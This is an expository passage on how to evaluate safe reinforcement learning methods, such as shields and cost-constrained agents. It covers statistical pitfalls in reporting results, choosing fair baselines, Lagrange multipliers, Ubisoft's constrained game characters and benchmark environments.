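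The final score is usually an average over the last part of training. Some papers report the best score instead, which depends partly on luck and on how many scores there were to choose from. If episode scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 100 episodes will be about 25 points above the average, and the best of 1,000 about 32 points above it. The best scores in Goodall and Belardinelli's 2023 Atari experiments are especially hard to interpret because each agent had only one run. The same bias affects the choice between algorithms. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a system that generates many learning algorithms and keeps the one with the highest score. The winning algorithms scored lower on seven of nine tasks when the researchers evaluated them again.

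Another common measure is the number of episodes an agent needs to reach a set score. It is easy to understand, but one lucky evaluation can change the result. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) examined a similar measure in a 7×7 grid world where agents had to pick up a red ball. A run counted as having learned the task if two evaluations in a row reached a success rate of at least 75 percent. Repeated evaluations of the same saved agents showed that 76 percent of the variation in whether a run met this criterion came from randomness in the evaluation. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two methods would take about ten runs per method using final success rates, but about a hundred using this criterion.

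The area under the learning curve takes all of training into account. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks with cost limits, define it as

$$\frac{1}{R^{*}\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1} R(t)\,dt$$

where $R(t)$ is the return after $t$ training steps, $T_0$ and $T_1$ are the start and end of training, and $R^{*}$ is the best final return among the methods being compared, leaving out the unconstrained agent. An agent whose return rises steadily from 0 to $R^{*}$ over the whole of training scores 0.5. One that gets there in the first tenth and stays there scores 0.95. The measure rewards early learning, but it combines speed and final quality in one number, so it is most useful next to the curve itself.

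### Violations per episode, per step and during training

Violation counts also depend on the length of an episode. Consider two agents in a game where a collision ends the episode:

| Agent | Average steps per episode | Episodes with a collision | Collisions per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10% | 5 |
| B | 200 | 20% | 1 |

Agent A is safer per episode, and agent B is safer per step. The rate per episode is probably more useful if each episode is one delivery, while the rate per step is more useful for a robot that patrols all day.

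An agent can also have few violations because it has stopped attempting the task. In the larger of the two maps that Ascari and colleagues used, agents with a penalty for violations had about 140 violations each in training, far fewer than some other methods, but they never learned to reach the goal. An agent can also improve its score while remaining unsafe. In the Pac-Man maze with four ghosts, the shielded agent scored much better but still lost every game. An evaluation therefore has to report both safety and task success.

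An agent can exceed a cost limit during training and still finish within it, so violations during training have to be measured separately. Tomilin and colleagues measure how far an agent's average cost is above the limit at each point in training, then average this excess over all of training. Periods below the limit count as zero, so they can't cancel out earlier violations. In a task where a simulated humanoid had to walk without going too fast, all four methods compared finished within the limit, but three had exceeded it during training. P3O, which raises its penalty while the agent exceeds the limit, learned fastest on average over the eight tasks and had the largest excess in seven of them.

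A working shield keeps the violation count at zero whether or not the policy is safe, so the count can't be used to judge the policy. The rate at which the shield intervenes is more informative. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the shield prevented all violations by the end of training, but the underlying policy was still unsafe.

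Interventions are easy to count with a post-shield. With a pre-shield, the agent cannot propose a blocked action, so the experimenter has to compute how much probability the policy would give to blocked actions without the mask. Both figures depend on how strict the shield is. A fall in the intervention rate during training suggests that the agent is learning the rule, but it could also mean that the agent now stays in a part of the game where the shield forbids few actions.

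### What a collision-free test shows

Suppose an agent plays 1,000 independent test episodes without a collision. If its true collision rate is $p$, the probability of this result is

$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

This falls to 0.05 when $p$ is about 0.003. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3 percent, or three collisions in every 1,000 episodes. For $n$ episodes without a collision, the limit is roughly $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes. (The earlier table of upper limits gives 0.37 percent for 1,000 attempts because it uses a two-sided range.)

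Comparisons of agents on rare events are just as uncertain. If one agent has three collisions in 1,000 episodes and another has none, that is only weak evidence that the second is safer. When two equally safe agents have three collisions between them, there is a one in four chance that the same agent had all three.

These calculations assume a fixed policy and apply only to the agent that played the episodes, because another training run could produce a worse one. By the same reasoning, if five training runs all produce safe agents, the share of runs that produce an unsafe one could still be as high as 45 percent. It takes 59 safe runs to lower that limit to 5 percent.

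If a shield's guarantee has been proved, it does not depend on such tests, but the tests can still reveal errors in the model or the code.

### Stability across runs and settings

Stability depends partly on how much repeated runs differ. In MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, a run either solves the task with a score of about −130 or fails with exactly −200. *RLDISCOVER* first evaluated one of its algorithms with three random seeds, averaging −178.6. With ten seeds, the average was −144.9, because eight of the ten runs succeeded. If one run in five fails, three runs will include at least two failures about 10 percent of the time. The share of successful runs describes this algorithm better than either average.

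Many researchers now report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it because a few extreme scores can distort an ordinary average. It is a good measure of typical reward but a poor measure of safety, because someone choosing a safety method also needs the results of the worst runs. In the MountainCar example, the interquartile mean would leave out both failed runs.

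Performance can also collapse late in training, which the curves that Politowicz and colleagues cut at their peak could not show. *Learning When to Act* (2026) gives an example from control tasks where the agent also chooses how long to wait before its next adjustment. It compares a hard override, which works like a post-shield, with an automatically adjusted penalty. The override allowed no violations. In the quadrotor task, the penalised agent's best saved version had violations in 35 percent of cases, and its final version had them in 59 percent. In the pendulum task, the final figure was 43 percent with a standard deviation of 49, so some runs must have been nearly free of violations while others had them in almost every case.

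The choice of settings can change which method appears to be best. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents to push a block to a goal while avoiding hazards. With the standard settings, the FOCOPS method earned a reward of about 50 and PPO with an adjustable penalty earned 25. Lowering the cap on the size of each policy update from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO's reward to 81. The cost stayed close to the constraint's limit in both cases. They ran each setting only three times, but the change is large. An experimenter who tunes a shielded agent carefully and leaves the baseline at its standard settings could easily mistake the effect of tuning for the effect of the shield.

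### What five seeds can establish

Many of the shielding experiments use five runs or fewer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which calls a result from one seed an anecdote, gives a simple confidence interval for the average of $n$ runs:

$$\bar{X} \pm t_{n-1,\,0.975}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{X}$ is the average, $s$ is the standard deviation across runs, and $t$ is a factor that is larger when there are fewer runs. The table shows how far the 95 percent interval extends on each side of the average.

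| Runs | Distance on each side, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.20 |

If the returns of five runs have a standard deviation of 20, the interval covers about 25 points in each direction. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ between two methods, an experimenter needs roughly

$$n = 15.7\,\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

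runs of each, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to the training of language models, where $\sigma$ was about 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes 99. Five runs per method can reliably detect only differences of about 1.8 standard deviations or more.

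Five runs per method can be enough to show that a shield prevents most collisions, but they are usually too few to show that it raises the final reward by a tenth. Suppose all five shielded runs have fewer violations than any of the five unshielded ones. If the shield made no difference, there would be 252 equally likely ways to divide the ten results into two groups of five, and only two of them would put the five lowest counts in one group. The probability of this is less than 1 percent. With three runs per method, it would be 10 percent.

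Researchers disagree somewhat about how many runs are enough. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, drew many small samples from 100 runs of each algorithm and found that the median scores in published papers could be far too high or too low. The median was still quite uncertain with 50 runs. They recommend publishing confidence intervals, often computed by bootstrapping (resampling the observed runs many times to see how much the average varies). *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) found that bootstrap intervals are unreliable with fewer than about 100 runs per method and task.

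By contrast, Tomilin and colleagues settled on ten runs in 2026. They ran every method 20 times on eight tasks and found that the typical interval shrank from 90 percent of the average score with two runs to 22 percent with five, then shrank slowly after that. On two tasks, however, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three runs had similar scores by chance. A narrow interval from a few runs is therefore weak evidence that a method is stable. Ten runs seem reasonable for large effects, and the stricter advice applies to ranking methods with similar scores.

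Extra test episodes can't replace extra training runs, because they reduce the uncertainty about each trained agent but not the differences between agents. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that using the same random seeds for both methods can help if a seed that is lucky for one method tends to be lucky for the other. This may help less with shields, because the two runs diverge as soon as the shield changes an action. Five pairs are also too few for the exact test that Reveron-Fonseca used. Even if the shielded agent wins all five, the two-sided p-value is 0.0625, above the usual limit of 0.05.

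### Choosing a fair baseline

Most experiments use only the unshielded baseline, which measures the shield's total effect but doesn't explain it. Other baselines can separate the possible causes.

| Baseline | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | The total effect of the shield |
| Agent with a penalty for violations | Whether blocking works better than discouraging |
| Agent trained under a cost limit | Whether blocking works better than a penalty that adjusts itself |
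| Agent that receives the shield's knowledge as an input | How much of the benefit comes from information |
| Agent with random actions blocked | How much of the benefit comes from having fewer actions |

Reveron-Fonseca's study of memory shows why a comparison should account for the information each agent has. An agent with memory succeeded 25 percentage points more often than one without, largely because it could keep track of the time, which was useful when each episode ended after 32 steps. When Reveron-Fonseca gave the time to an agent without memory but with a network of the same size, the gap shrank to 3.3 points, so the original gap was not good evidence that the task required memory. A shield can also give an agent information, such as the exact position of the pipes in Flappy Bird. Carr and colleagues tested for this effect in one of their games by giving an agent the mask but leaving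 it free to ignore it, and this agent did much worse than a shielded one.

Random blocking is less common. In the small grid world, a random mask could block any one of the five actions at (2,1) instead of always blocking east. The mask has to block actions as often as the real shield does, and in the same places. A fixed mask could cut off the only route to the goal, while one that changes at every step mostly adds noise, so it makes sense to try several fixed masks. If agents with random masks learned nearly as fast as the shielded agent, having fewer actions to choose from would explain most of the shield's benefit.

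A fair comparison also requires trying several values for the penalty and the cost limit, and giving each method about the same amount of tuning. Differences in prior knowledge are harder to remove. The researchers who tested the recovery-based shield concede that their comparison with cost-limit methods is not directly fair, because only their method starts with a precomputed backup controller.

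### Cost limits and Ubisoft's game characters

Most cost-limit methods use a penalty that adjusts itself, known as a Lagrange multiplier. The agent maximises its return minus $\lambda$ times its cost, and after each round of training the program updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the average cost measured in that round, $d$ is the limit, and $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose the limit in the grid world is a collision in 5 percent of episodes, the agent collides in 25 percent, and $\eta$ is 1. The multiplier then rises by 0.2 per round while the collision rate stays at 25 percent, and falls when the rate drops below 5 percent. Each update uses only costs that have already occurred, so the multiplier can go too high and then too low. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) describes later versions that damp these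 swings, and an alternative called constrained policy optimization, which checks the limit at every policy update.

The game company Ubisoft has used a cost limit to control how non-player characters behave. An agent trained to cross a map learned to jump for no reason and to swing its view from side to side. Another, in the fighting game For Honor, learned to run away and ambush its opponent. Both strategies were good ways to earn reward, but a human player would find them odd. The designers could subtract a penalty from the reward for each jump, but the right size for the penalty is hard to choose, and the number of combinations of penalties to try grows exponentially with the number of rules.

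In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) changed the standard method in three ways. The cost of a behaviour is 1 when it occurs and 0 otherwise, so the designer can state the limit as a frequency:

$$\frac{1}{Z}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}[\text{jump at step } t]\Big] \le 0.1$$

$Z$ is the sum of the discount weights, so this rule allows jumping in about 10 percent of steps. A softmax function also keeps the multipliers in proportion to each other, because the multiplier for a rule that the agent can't satisfy would otherwise grow without limit and disrupt learning. Finally, the designer adds task success as a rule, which keeps some weight on the main reward while the agent is still failing at the task.

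The last change addresses a problem from the first test, where an agent had to reach a goal in an arena under up to five rules. Without the rules, the agent solved the task but stepped into lava and ran out of energy. With the standard multipliers, it became so cautious that it never learned to reach the goal. With the extra rule, it quickly learned the task while following all the other rules. The same settings also worked in a larger 3D world with rough terrain, buildings and jump pads.

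This approach suits rules about style, where an occasional breach does no harm and the designer cares mainly about the finished character.

### Shields against cost limits

In recent comparisons on the same tasks, shields mostly did better on safety during training. *ProSh* (2025), whose shield relies on a learned estimate of cost, reports far fewer violations than other methods, even early in training. In *Learning When to Act*, the agent with the hard override also did better on its task than the one with the adjustable penalty, because it could safely wait longer between adjustments.

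The most detailed comparison is by Ascari and colleagues (November 2026). Their agents drive through a simulated city to a fixed goal and earn a reward of 1 on arrival, discounted for each step taken. During school hours, pedestrians block the shortest route. The larger map also has a military zone that is always off limits. On the smaller map, the car repeats its previous move with probability 0.3 whatever the agent chooses, so it may not stop in time.

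Their shield doesn't remove actions completely. It multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, and rescales the results:

$$\pi^{+}(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first action is safe with probability 0.1 and the others are certainly safe, the shield changes these probabilities to about 0.09, 0.55 and 0.36. An earlier version of this shield considers only the next step. The new version applies the formula to whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction to the north, and learns from experience how likely each manoeuvre is to stay safe until it ends.

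Each method was run ten times. On the smaller map, every method learned to reach the goal. When the new shield learned its safety estimates during training, it had 80 percent fewer violations than the cost-limit method and 75 percent fewer than the one-step shield. When it had learned them beforehand, it had 99 and 98 percent fewer. The first comparison is fairer, because learning the estimates beforehand takes a separate phase of data collection.

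On the larger map, the cost-limit method could be safe or successful but not both. The table shows averages over three runs with a limit of zero as the multiplier's step size increased.

| Step size | Return | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.607 | 817 |
| 0.02 | 0.405 | 638 |
| 0.05 | 0.203 | 370 |
| 0.15 | 0.000 | 206 |

The middle two returns are almost exactly two thirds and one third of the first. Most likely, two of the three runs solved the task in one case and one run did in the other, so a larger step size made complete failure more likely, rather than making the agent drive slightly worse. For the main comparison, Ascari and colleagues chose the safest setting that still solved the task, a limit of 0.05. The shield that learned during training also reached the goal, with 83 percent fewer violations than this version.

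Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large across ten runs, but the shield had better information than the agents. The agents observed only their position and whether school was in session, while the shield read sensors for pedestrians and the military zone in the four neighbouring cells. Ascari and colleagues did not test an agent that received the sensor readings as input, or one whose moves were blocked at random, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from blocking unsafe moves.

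### The test environments

The choice of test environment also favours some methods over others, because each one leaves something out.

| Environment | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds (2017) | Small two-dimensional grids | Realistic physics |
| MiniGridSafe (2026) | Grids with slippery tiles and adversaries, and a matching model for each | Errors in the model, and games too large to store state by state |
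| Safety-Gymnasium (2023) | Simulated 3D robots that navigate and walk | A ready-made finite model for computing a shield |
| CRAX (2026) | Similar robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, with faster simulation | Safety standards other than a limit on average cost |

MiniGridSafe, by Pranger and Könighofer, suits computed shields because it supplies the model they need. Safety-Gymnasium suits cost-limit methods, which need only a cost signal. To use a shield there, a researcher must first write a simplified model or have the agent learn one, as Goodall and Belardinelli did in Safety-Gymnasium's predecessor, Safety Gym. A paper that tests its method in only one of these environments may therefore show it under the most favourable conditions.

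A cost limit can also be too high to show whether a safety method works. Tomilin and colleagues count an agent as safe if its cost stays below 25 per episode, and even the plain PPO agent met this standard in the easiest versions of two CRAX tasks. A shield designed to prevent all violations is meant to meet a much stricter standard, but a table that lists only which agents are below 25 doesn't distinguish it from an agent just under the limit.

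Simulator speed affects how reliable the results can be, because researchers with slower simulators have a strong incentive to stop at three or five runs. On the same hardware, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at between 3,000 and 20,000 simulated steps per second, and CRAX was 25 to 180 times faster. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full set of experiments took two weeks on one graphics processor and would have taken nearly a year with Safety-Gymnasium. Faster simulation hasn't made the tasks easy, though. When the agents had to learn from camera images, no method, including PPO without any constraint, learned anything useful in five of the eight CRAX tasks.
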